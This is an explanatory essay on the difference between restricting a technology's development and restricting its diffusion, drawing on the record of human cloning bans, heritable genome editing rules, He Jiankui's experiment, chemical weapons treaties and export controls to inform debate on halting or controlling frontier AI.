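# Restricting Development versus Restricting Diffusion: The Record of Technology Controls and Its Bearing on AI

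## What is the difference between restricting development and restricting diffusion?

Governments restrict technologies they consider dangerous, and scientists sometimes restrict their own work first. A *development restriction* stops people from researching a technology, building it for the first time or advancing it past a set point. A *diffusion restriction* allows the technology to exist but limits who may make, sell, export, own or use it. Laws that forbid doctors from starting a pregnancy with a cloned human embryo are development restrictions, because no birth of a cloned baby has been confirmed. Requiring a company to get a licence before it ships advanced chipmaking machines to certain countries is a diffusion restriction, because the machines already exist and the rule limits who can get them.

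AI has made this distinction a practical matter. Some proposals of 2025 and 2026 would stop anyone from building AI systems beyond a certain power, while export rules already in force limit who may buy the chips such systems need. People on all sides of this debate argue from precedent, most often from restrictions on human cloning, heritable genome editing (changing an embryo's DNA so that the change passes to later generations), chemical and biological weapons, CFCs (the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damaged the ozone layer) and exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military applications). Most people would call several of these restrictions "bans", though they act at different points in a technology's life.

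### The stages of a technology

A nerve agent is a convenient example. A chemist studies how a family of compounds affects the nervous system, and someone synthesises a new and far more toxic member of the family. A government builds a plant and fills shells with the agent. It then sells some of the shells to an ally, or a spy steals the recipe, and finally a soldier fires one of the shells.

A different rule could apply at each step. A limit on research would stop the chemist, though almost no state has one. A ban on developing new agents applies to the synthesis, a production ban to the plant, and an export licence or a ban on transfer to the sale. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, so a state could do everything up to the moment the soldier fires without breaking it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives much the same list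 for arms control in general: access to the underlying technology, development, production and use.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) uses a simpler scheme with three stages. It sorts rules by who enforces them (professional bodies, states or international organisations) and by whether they act at development, proliferation or deployment. *Proliferation* is the spread of the ability to make or hold a technology to more states, firms or people. *Deployment* is putting the technology to use, including releasing it to customers. In the example, the research and first synthesis belong to development, the sale or theft to proliferation and the firing to deployment. Bulk production falls between development and proliferation, but a limit on it counts here as a diffusion restriction because the agent already exists by then.

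The distinction also applies to the spread of knowledge. In 1940, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the physicist Leó Szilard persuaded a colleague, Louis Turner, not to publish the idea for a plutonium bomb. Szilard's request was a diffusion restriction, even though it concerned research, because Turner had already had the idea and the request kept it from others, including Germany's physicists.

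The choice of which stage to restrict depends partly on how dangerous people think a technology is. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the greater the perceived danger, the earlier people want to intervene, because an early rule that fails still leaves room for later ones. But they also point out that development is harder to monitor than deployment, and harder to reverse when a violation is discovered. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit, where others can see them, but does not forbid research on how to do it.

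### Joy's relinquishment and Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known modern call to stop the development of dangerous technologies is Bill Joy's *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large facilities, but that knowledge alone would be enough to do harm with the new technologies, whose products could also copy themselves. He considered building defences but rejected the idea because they would come too late and would be about as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. He instead proposed relinquishment, by which he meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

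This is the most demanding kind of development restriction, because it covers the research itself. Joy's evidence that it could work is weaker than his argument for wanting it. His main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. But the United States already knew how to make the weapons it gave up, and a state abandoning a technology is quite different from the whole world declining to discover one.

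Joy also conceded that checking compliance would be hard, and hardest where forbidden work looks like legitimate work. He proposed a system like the one for biological weapons on a far larger scale. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification provisions, that is, no agreed means by which its parties check on each other. (Talks on adding some were under way when he wrote, and they collapsed the following year.)

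Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the technologies were inevitable and that the sensible course was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The futurist Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, called global relinquishment obviously unrealistic. The main question is whether the technologies are in fact inevitable. If they are, a development restriction can only delay them, and its supporters should say how long the delay would last and how they would use it.

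The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), disputes the idea that technological development is inevitable. He lists technologies that governments considered and then dropped, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He adds that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes they began or contemplated. But other countries already had the bomb, so the abandoned programmes are evidence about proliferation, or how far a weapon spreads once it exists.

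The other classic statement is older and is not specifically about catastrophe. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early in its life, but nobody knows enough about its harms then to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

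Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 the car's design and use would have been easy to change, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but so many other things depended on cars that changing them meant changing much else. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that this knowledge comes late because a new technology is still changing and its effects show only once people have deployed it widely.

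Each kind of restriction faces one half of this dilemma. Advocates of restricting development must make their case before the harm has happened, so they argue from forecasts, analogies or moral objections to the act itself. Advocates of restricting diffusion can often point to victims or measurements, but they face opposition from companies and customers who would lose from the restriction.

Collingridge probably stated the dilemma too neatly. Croy objects that ignorance comes in degrees, since people in 1990 could predict the consequences of the electric car much better than people in 1908 could predict those of the petrol car. The main effect of a new nerve agent is also easy to predict. The dilemma is therefore strongest for general-purpose technologies with many ordinary uses, and weakest for technologies designed to kill.

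Collingridge advised society to prefer technologies that are "corrigible", meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He did not conclude that society should ban technologies early. Croy replies that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can estimate early on whether it will be worth the price. The advice still helps with one question, how to design a halt. A *moratorium* is a halt meant to be temporary, to be lifted when stated conditions are met, so it is easier to correct than a permanent ban. The standard example is research on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources). Biologists suspended the research, then met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and let it resume under safety rules. Emery-Xu and colleagues stress that the aim from the start was to put guardrails around the work, not to end it.

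### Where the five cases fall

| Case | Research and first making (development) | Production and spread (proliferation) | Sale and use (deployment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Several countries, Britain among them, allow research on cloned embryos but forbid a pregnancy | No rule of note | The ban on pregnancies also stops clinics from offering the service |
| Heritable genome editing | Several countries let laboratories edit embryos but forbid a pregnancy | No rule of note | The ban on pregnancies also stops clinics from offering the service |
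| Chemical and biological weapons | Treaties forbid developing the weapons; medical and defensive research stays legal | Treaties forbid production, stockpiling and transfer | The Geneva Protocol forbids use in war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids any use |
| CFCs | No rule | A 1987 treaty, the Montreal Protocol, led to the end of nearly all production and limited trade with outsiders | Owners could keep running old equipment |
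| Export controls | No rule on work at home | Exporters need a licence to send goods, software or knowledge abroad | Licences can limit who uses the goods, and for what |

The bans in the first column are narrower than the word "ban" suggests. Many of the laws on cloning and genome editing allow laboratory research and forbid only the first use in a human pregnancy. These laws still restrict development, because pregnancy is the step that would produce a cloned or edited child. But scientists can keep improving the method up to that step, so the laws have to remain effective as the technique gets easier every year.

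Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as given on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty* page, bars parties from ever developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, retaining, transferring or using chemical weapons, and from helping anyone else do so. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify the convention as a restriction on development because they sort each regime by the stage at which it mainly acts, but its prohibitions cover all three stages. The convention does not forbid chemistry itself, and its preamble, reproduced by PacLII (the Pacific Islands Legal Information Institute), states a wish to promote the exchange of scientific and technical information for permitted purposes.

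People who cite precedents for a ban on invention do not always notice this difference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which states would neither develop nor deploy AI far more capable than humans. It cites the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as a precedent for preventing the development of a dangerous technology, but that protocol prohibits states only from using or transferring such lasers, not from developing them.

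### The same stages in AI

Developers *train* an AI model by exposing it to large amounts of data and adjusting it until it performs well. *Compute* is the computing power needed to train or run a model, and most of it comes from specialised chips. The first phase of training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Training produces a set of numbers called the *model weights*, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, and the developer cannot recall them afterwards. Running a model takes far less compute than training it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that a model which needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster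 of only a few. He also estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

Training a new model is therefore development, publishing or stealing its weights is proliferation, and releasing it to customers is deployment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses the same order for AI systems that can automate AI research. The first line of defence is to prevent anyone from developing them, and the second is to prevent their spread.

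Chip export controls are harder to classify because they restrict the diffusion of one technology and partly restrict the development of another. They limit who can get chips that are already on sale, which slows the development of AI models in countries that cannot get the chips. An argument about whether such controls "work" can go wrong if one side is thinking of chips and the other of AI models.

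Collingridge's problem applies here too. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may choose useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. Barnett thinks waiting is riskier for AI than usual, because nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips or how capable a model would make restraint impossible. He recommends cheap steps now, such as tracking chips, that would keep a later halt possible. His paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and someone less worried might weigh the costs of those steps differently.

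### When has a restriction held?

A restriction has *held* if the forbidden thing did not happen, stayed rare, or came much later than it otherwise would have. Judging each case therefore requires knowing whether the thing happened, who did it and how often, and how long the rule delayed it compared with what would plausibly have happened otherwise.

A single breach does more damage to a restriction on development than to one on diffusion. Once someone breaches a ban on developing a technology, the technology exists, and only diffusion restrictions can help from then on. A restriction on diffusion can still be useful after several breaches. As Emery-Xu and colleagues observe, a tenth nuclear-armed state upsets the balance of power much less than the first did.

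Delay is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires guessing what would have happened without the rule. Some comparisons make the guess less arbitrary. For cloning, one can look at how fast scientists progressed with other mammals, where few laws restricted the work, and at how many people wanted a cloned child. For CFCs, one can look at the trend in production before the treaty, and for export controls, at how soon the targeted country made its own version or bought one elsewhere.

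Many technologies arrive late for reasons other than law, so rules can easily get too much credit for a delay. The flying shuttle, a simple improvement to the loom, appeared in 1733, some five thousand years after people began weaving. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay describes how English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas thinks rules also often get too little credit, because people remember failures of arms control and forget weapons that were never built. Later observers also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even where officials gave it up because of its risks or a treaty.

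Secrecy can make it hard to tell whether a restricted technology has been developed at all. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite South Africa as a state that developed nuclear weapons undetected. A lack of reported breaches is therefore weak evidence of compliance with restrictions on weapons work, which a government can hide in a laboratory. It is much stronger evidence for restrictions on CFCs, which scientists can measure in the air.

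## Has the prohibition of human cloning held?

In 1996 a Scottish ewe gave birth to Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. Within two years European governments had signed a treaty against cloning people. Thirty years on, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person, so the prohibition has held. It is much less clear that the prohibition is the reason. The procedure is dangerous and mostly fails, and few people seem to want it, so there might be no cloned people even without laws against it.

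### How nuclear transfer works and why it fails

Scientists made Dolly by *somatic cell nuclear transfer*. (Somatic cells are the body's ordinary cells, as opposed to eggs and sperm.) A scientist removes the nucleus, which holds nearly all of the DNA, from an unfertilised egg. She then fuses the egg with a body cell from the animal she wants to copy, usually with an electric pulse, so the egg has a full set of genes from one individual. A further electrical or chemical signal makes the egg divide as though a sperm had fertilised it. If it grows into an embryo, she transfers it to a surrogate mother.

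Cloning from a skin cell is difficult because the cell's DNA carries chemical tags that keep some genes on and others off. The egg has to reset these tags within days, and it does so badly. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared cloned monkey embryos with embryos from ordinary fertilisation. One kind of tag, methylation, covered 30.0% of the relevant sites in the clones and 39.6% in the fertilised embryos, and some genes that should work from only one parent's copy worked from both. The clones' placentas were overgrown and chalky. Nearly half of a sample of cloned rhesus embryos developed far enough in the dish to be worth transferring. But of the 484 the team transferred by the standard method, only 35 implanted, and nearly all of those died before birth.

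| Animal | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Surviving clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly the sheep, 1996 | 29 | 13 | 1 |
| Crab-eating macaques, 2018 | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| Crab-eating macaques, 2019 | 325 | 65 | 5 |
| Rhesus monkeys, standard method, 2024 | 484 | 96 | 0 |
| Rhesus monkeys, replaced placenta, 2024 | 11 | 7 | 1 |

Dolly's often-cited success rate of one in 277 is based on the number of eggs her makers fused, only 29 of which became embryos fit to transfer. Liao and colleagues put the usual live birth rate at 1% to 3% of cloned embryos in most mammals and 5% to 20% in cattle.

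The two macaques born in 2018 were the first primates cloned from body cells, according to the review *Embryo-Engineered Nonhuman Primate Models*. Cloning them required two drug-like treatments that help the egg reset the tags. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reports five more, produced by the same approach as models of disease. That approach failed in rhesus monkeys, where the only baby born alive died within a day. Liao and colleagues then moved the inner cells of cloned embryos, which become the fetus, into the outer shells of normally fertilised embryos, which become the placenta. One healthy male resulted, and he was still alive more than two years later. The team made 113 cloned embryos to get 11 worth transferring, so the yield per embryo was still under 1%. The new method needed fewer surrogates, but one birth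 is too few to say how many fewer.

At the 2019 rate, each surviving macaque took 65 embryos and 13 surrogates. If people were like macaques, a doctor would need about a dozen women to carry clones for each surviving child, and others to donate eggs. Most of the surrogates would probably never become pregnant, since only 22 of the 96 rhesus surrogates did with the standard method. Humans might be easier to clone than macaques, since doctors have far more practice with human embryos, but nobody could find out without running those risks.

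### What the law forbids

The first binding international rule was the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998). It prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being with the same nuclear genes as another, living or dead, and allows no exceptions. The protocol came into force in March 2001. The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 24 states that had ratified it by November 2025. Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan were all free to sign but had never done so.

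Some countries that stayed out of the protocol restricted cloning through their own laws. Germany already had a strict embryo law, and Japan's parliament prohibited human cloning in 2000, as *Review of the Oscillation of Research Regulations for Bioethics* recounts. The British government believed that its existing embryo law covered cloning until 15 November 2001, when the High Court ruled that the law did not apply to embryos made by nuclear transfer. The ruling left the fertility regulator unable to block cloning by refusing a licence, according to the government's notes on the legislation that followed. Within three weeks, Parliament passed the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, which made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. A broader 2008 law has since replaced it.

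That wording does not cover research, and the attempt at a world treaty eventually failed over the difference between cloning for research and cloning for pregnancy. The General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty in December 2001 (United Nations, *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, 2002). Hardly any government wanted to defend cloning babies, but the United States and its allies also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, and countries with stem cell programmes refused. The General Assembly settled for a declaration, which it adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning* summarises the non-binding text as asking states to prohibit all human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity and the protection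 of human life. Britain's ambassador called it "a weak, nonbinding political statement", and Britain, South Korea and the Netherlands promised to continue research cloning, according to Fox News (2015).

The United States has no federal statute against reproductive cloning. The House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither. Some states have their own bans, and the Food and Drug Administration has maintained since 1998 that anyone who wants to try must first get its permission. The Dickey-Wicker amendment of 1996 also barred federal funds for research that creates or destroys human embryos. *Differential Technology Development* notes that private and state money kept embryonic stem cell research going anyway.

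Britain, Belgium, Sweden, Singapore, South Korea and other countries allow research on cloned human embryos under licence or official approval. Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002* makes it an offence to place a cloned embryo in a body, but licensed scientists can create one.

This research has made the first half of the forbidden procedure, creating a cloned embryo, possible. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk reported stem cells from cloned human embryos, but investigators found that he had made up his data. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon did derive such cells in 2013, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and Cord Blood Cells*, did so with frozen eggs. Competent laboratories can therefore make cloned human embryos that grow for several days, to about the age at which fertility clinics transfer ordinary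 embryos.

But fewer laboratories have reason to get that far. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells back into stem cells by adding four genes, and it did the same with human cells in 2007. These cells served as a *substitute*, another technology that meets the same need well enough for users to give up the first. Yamanaka's method needs no human eggs, which nuclear transfer requires and *Plasticity of Cells and Ex Vivo Production of Red Blood Cells* describes as very difficult to obtain. Some of the slow progress in human cloning is therefore due to a better way of making stem cells rather than to the ban.

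### The clones that never appeared

Around 2000, many people expected a cloned child within months. The media scholar Dave Karpf has collected these predictions from the magazine *Wired*. Richard Seed, a physicist who had announced that he would clone a person before Congress could stop him, wrote in 1998 that cloning was inevitable and that someone else would do it if he did not. In February 2001 the magazine predicted on its cover that there would be a human clone within 12 months. The head of Infigen, a company that owned cloning patents, was sure that somebody had already done it because it was "too bloody easy".

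Two groups later claimed to have tried. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by the Raelians, a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve. It promised independent DNA tests but never produced any. Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist in Kentucky, said in 2004 that he had placed a cloned embryo in a woman, who did not become pregnant. In 2009 he told *The Independent* that he had placed 11 in four women, again without a birth. Nobody has verified either account. Zavos's failure would not be surprising, since with a 2% chance per embryo, 11 embryos would produce a baby about one time in five.

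Karpf thinks the predictions failed because the people who made them imagined a lone genius. Cloning takes a team, and each member of a university team would have to deceive an ethics board and risk being sacked for a procedure that would probably not work. He also argues that private investors rarely pay for research while the science is still uncertain. His argument explains well why universities stayed away, but it is weaker on the private sector, because companies did go on to clone animals.

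### A legal trade in animals

Few laws restrict dog cloning. Viagen, a Texas company founded in 2002 with rights to the technology behind Dolly, charges about $50,000 for a dog or cat and $85,000 for a horse, according to Dallas Innovates. It also clones livestock for breeders, who mainly want copies of exceptional animals. In 2008 the Food and Drug Administration concluded that meat and milk from cloned cattle, pigs and goats were as safe as any other. Colossal Biosciences, which aims to bring back extinct species, bought Viagen in November 2025. FOX 13's *Tom Brady used Texas-based company to help clone his dog* (2025) reports that Brady, a former American football player who had invested in Colossal, then revealed that his dog Junie was a clone of his late dog Lua.

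Colossal says that Viagen has cloned 15 species, including Przewalski's horse, with two horses cloned from tissue that a zoo froze in 1980. Colossal also reports success rates near 80% for several of these species, far above published figures, but does not define success. It could be counting customers who eventually got an animal, even if many embryos and pregnancies failed first.

The animal trade shows that people will clone despite poor odds when the law permits it and the failures cause little concern. The animal cloning market is also small. Viagen, which calls itself the world's leading cloning company, had 25 employees at the time of the sale.

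The newest commercial interest in human cloning is in replacement organs and bodies. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that John Schloendorn, founder of the startup R3 Bio, had been pitching investors on "brainless clones" of people, which would supply organs or even a new body for an old person's brain. Tangermann's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* reports that the company denied any intent to create human clones, though a cofounder said the team reserved the right to discuss hypothetical futures. R3 Bio's own notice, which Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) reproduces and mocks, describes its work as microscopic structures in cell culture and leaves open whether the reports were accurate.

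Others hope to get the organs without cloning an embryo. *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine* (Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi, 2025) proposes growing "bodyoids", human bodies incapable of consciousness, from stem cells, and acknowledges that the ethical concerns are substantial. Renewal Bio, a company cofounded by the biologist Jacob Hanna, hopes to grow embryo-like structures from stem cells as a source of youthful replacement cells. Only about one attempt in a hundred produces a correctly formed structure, according to *The astonishing embryo models of Jacob Hanna* (2025). The longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson announced in July 2026 that he had cloned himself as a newborn, but *Bryan Johnson Says He’s Cloned Himself “As a Newborn”* (Landymore, 2026) explains that he had only had some of his cells turned into stem cells.

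These projects are a long way from working, but they could expose a gap in the law. The British offence of 2001 was placing an embryo in a woman. Growing a body in an artificial womb would fall outside it, and a structure grown from stem cells might not count as an embryo. No artificial womb can do this yet, so a cloned body would still need a surrogate. Jose Cibelli, who was among the first to try to clone human embryos, told *MIT Technology Review* that someone would have to persuade a woman to carry a fetus that was going to be abnormal.

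### Law, danger or lack of demand?

Sandberg attributes the success of the cloning ban to very low demand. He gives no figures, but his general account of bans supports this explanation. He holds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. Of these conditions, only low demand fits cloning, because a fertility clinic with a good microscope is neither large nor conspicuous, and no single authority governs cloning worldwide.

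Demand for human cloning is low partly because most infertile couples can have a child through IVF, if necessary by injecting a single sperm into the egg, and others can use donor eggs or sperm. A clone would also be genetically related to only one of its parents, as that parent's late-born twin. Cloning offers something unique only to people who produce no eggs or sperm and insist on a genetic link, people who want a copy of themselves, and the bereaved. *Wired*'s 2001 article featured a wealthy father who wanted his dead son back, and the pet-cloning trade suggests that some bereaved people would pay $50,000. But demand is also low because the procedure is dangerous and disreputable, and a safe, legal version might attract many more customers.

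There is stronger evidence that danger held back human cloning. Scientists had good medical reasons to clone monkeys, and no law comparable to the human bans stopped them, yet they took 22 years after Dolly to produce a surviving clone from a body cell. Human cloning would probably have been slow even without laws against it. The comparison is imperfect, because human embryos were easier to study and obtain, and a reckless clinic with hundreds of eggs might have succeeded earlier. Still, the law deserves little credit for preventing human cloning in the first decade or two.

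The law and professional taboo probably had their greatest effect by keeping out good fertility clinics, which had the eggs, the skill and the paying patients, but also had licences to lose. That left Clonaid and Zavos, who had customers but apparently not the ability. Taboo alone is a weaker barrier than it looks, since a scientist produced gene-edited babies in 2018 despite a very similar taboo against doing so. Unlike with cloning, however, most embryos survived gene editing.

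Better evidence could distinguish between the three explanations. Clinics in places without a ban could report how often patients ask for cloning, and researchers could survey infertile people about whether they would want it if it were as safe as IVF. Prosecutions or refused applications would show that the law had stopped particular people. The most informative evidence will probably come from cloning monkeys. If Liao and colleagues' method becomes reliable, danger will no longer explain the absence of cloned people. If nobody then clones a child in countries without a ban, demand must be low, but if people try only in those countries, the bans are preventing it elsewhere.

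## Has the prohibition of gene-edited babies held?

Biologists restricted genetic engineering before any government did. By the early 1970s they could make recombinant DNA, and some worried about what would happen if genes from a cancer-causing virus ended up in human gut bacteria. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or splice DNA from animal viruses into them. Nobody could enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

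The halt lasted seven months, until the Asilomar meeting of February 1975. About 140 scientists attended, along with some lawyers and journalists, and the scientists agreed that precautions should match the risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few of the most dangerous experiments would be postponed for longer. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

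The "Asilomar Ban" mentioned in *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* was a moratorium, and a fairly easy one. The scientists who stopped wanted to start again soon, and they could check their precautions on bacteria in a sealed room. The organisers also kept the ethics of altering people off the agenda, so nobody had to settle a moral disagreement. Editing human embryos is harder on both counts, because many people object to it in any form, and the final test of whether an edited embryo is healthy is to let it develop into a child.

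### Editing a patient and editing an embryo

Doctors already edit patients' genes. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease in which doctors remove a patient's blood-forming cells, edit them and put them back. The change affects only blood cells, so the patient's children do not inherit it. Heritable editing alters an embryo so early that the change can reach every cell, including those that will become eggs or sperm.

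Embryo editing is attractive partly because it could be cheaper than treating patients. Gene therapies often cost millions of dollars each, while Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded the embryo-editing company Preventive, estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars because it would take only a single injection in a dish. Treating patients can also be dangerous, and Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a 27-year-old man who died in 2022 of an immune reaction to the virus that delivered his gene therapy.

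The usual tool is CRISPR, a molecular system that finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts it. The cell then repairs the cut, and scientists try to steer the repair by supplying a correct copy of the sequence. CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place, which is called an *off-target* edit. The cell can also botch the repair of a cut made in the right place, and occasionally it loses a whole chromosome. Newer methods called base editing and prime editing avoid breaking both strands of the DNA. According to Undark, a recent study of prime editing in body cells reduced unintended insertions and deletions to fewer than one in every 500 edits. But Dieter Egli, whose laboratory at Columbia University has tried base editing in human embryos, told the magazine that nobody has tested these tools extensively in embryos.

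The other problem is *mosaicism*, in which CRISPR edits some of an embryo's cells and misses others, or edits them differently. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those cells may be fine when the rest are not. The National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) found it "difficult to envision" a test that could determine this before pregnancy.

A failed cloning attempt usually produces no baby, so biology prevents much of what the ban prohibits. A badly edited embryo, however, can grow into a living child with undetected defects. A reckless clinic could therefore produce an edited baby much more easily than a cloned one, so the rules matter more for gene editing.

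### Where the rules draw the line

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the policies of 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96.

| Policy in the 96 countries | Editing embryos for laboratory research | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibits | 19 | 70 |
| Prohibits, with exceptions | 4 | 5 |
| Explicitly permits | 11 | 0 |
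| Unclear or no policy | 62 | 21 |

Two of the researchers worked at the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing. In the center's press statement, *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, they concluded that a global agreement could be within reach. The large count includes guidelines and professional codes as well as statutes. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* points out that a doctor can go to prison for breaking a law but may not for ignoring a guideline. Much of the law predates gene editing and does not mention it.

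The United States restricts heritable editing through its budget. Since fiscal 2016, Congress has attached a clause, or rider, to the yearly bill that funds the FDA (Roll Call, *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research in Ag. bill*, 2019). Anyone who wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the FDA, and the application takes effect after 30 days unless the agency objects. The original House proposal, which Reardon (2015) described in *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*, would have stopped the agency from spending money to evaluate research on heritable editing. That alone might have backfired, because the FDA could not have objected to an application it was unable to review. The fiscal 2026 wording, in U.S. Congress' *H. R. 5371*, avoids this problem by treating any application that involves a heritable change to a human embryo as though the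 FDA had never received it.

The rider does not restrict privately funded laboratory work, and it lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee put it back two weeks later, according to Biopolitical Times' *What Rider?*. The House passed it again in June 2026 as part of its bill for fiscal 2027, as Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) noted in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*. If it lapsed, the FDA could consider applications to edit embryos for pregnancy, but would probably refuse them until it had seen good evidence from animals.

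### He Jiankui's experiment

Chinese scientists reported the first edited human embryos, which were not viable, in 2015. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said that nobody should use the method to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in favour, but within three years someone had done so.

He Jiankui, a physicist by training, worked at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. From 2017 he recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He planned to disable CCR5 in their embryos, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells, because some people inherit a broken version of the gene and resist infection. In the autumn of 2018 one of the women gave birth to twin girls, and a second woman had a baby in 2019.

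The experiment was poor even judged by its own aim. Neither twin had the natural mutation. One had new, unstudied changes in both copies of the gene, and the other kept a normal copy and so probably gained little protection. He Jiankui's own data showed signs of mosaicism. The girls did not need the edit to avoid their father's infection, since clinics can wash HIV out of sperm, and He Jiankui's team had done so.

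Chinese health ministry rules had barred clinics from implanting genetically altered embryos since 2003, but breaking them carried no criminal penalty. Government investigators found that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and paid for the project with money he raised himself. Chinese rules also kept people with HIV out of fertility treatment, so he arranged for others to take the volunteers' blood tests. He had gone on unpaid leave from his university, which said it knew nothing about the work.

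Several American scientists did know. At least one, a Nobel laureate, objected in private, but none went public. The story broke on 25 November 2018, when *MIT Technology Review* reported on an entry he had filed that month in China's register of clinical trials. The Associated Press reported the births within hours, he released videos announcing them, and three days later he defended the work at a second summit in Hong Kong. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000.

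The ethics committee, the hospital and the university all failed to catch him, and the authorities acted only after the press reported the case. He had registered the trial and courted journalists because he expected to be famous. A clinic that wanted secrecy could probably have kept its work hidden, since an edited child looks like any other. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* describes his as the only publicly known case of births from edited embryos, but others could have gone unreported.

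Still, the response was stronger than the original rules. China amended its criminal code so that from 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can go to prison for up to seven years. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples. He sought official approval, but Russia's health ministry declared the plan premature, and he has not reported a pregnancy. Prohibitions seem to work well on scientists who ask permission, and most scientists do.

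By the test used for cloning, the prohibition has held in the weaker sense that edited babies have stayed rare. One man produced three, and nobody is known to have produced another in the eight years since. The prohibition did much less to delay the first birth, which came only three years after the first edited embryo.

### The 2019 call for a moratorium

In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, among them the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. They wanted a fixed period, perhaps five years, in which no country would allow any clinical use. After that a country could approve a particular use if it gave the world notice, judged the use justified after an open review, and had broad agreement among its citizens. Laboratory research could continue throughout.

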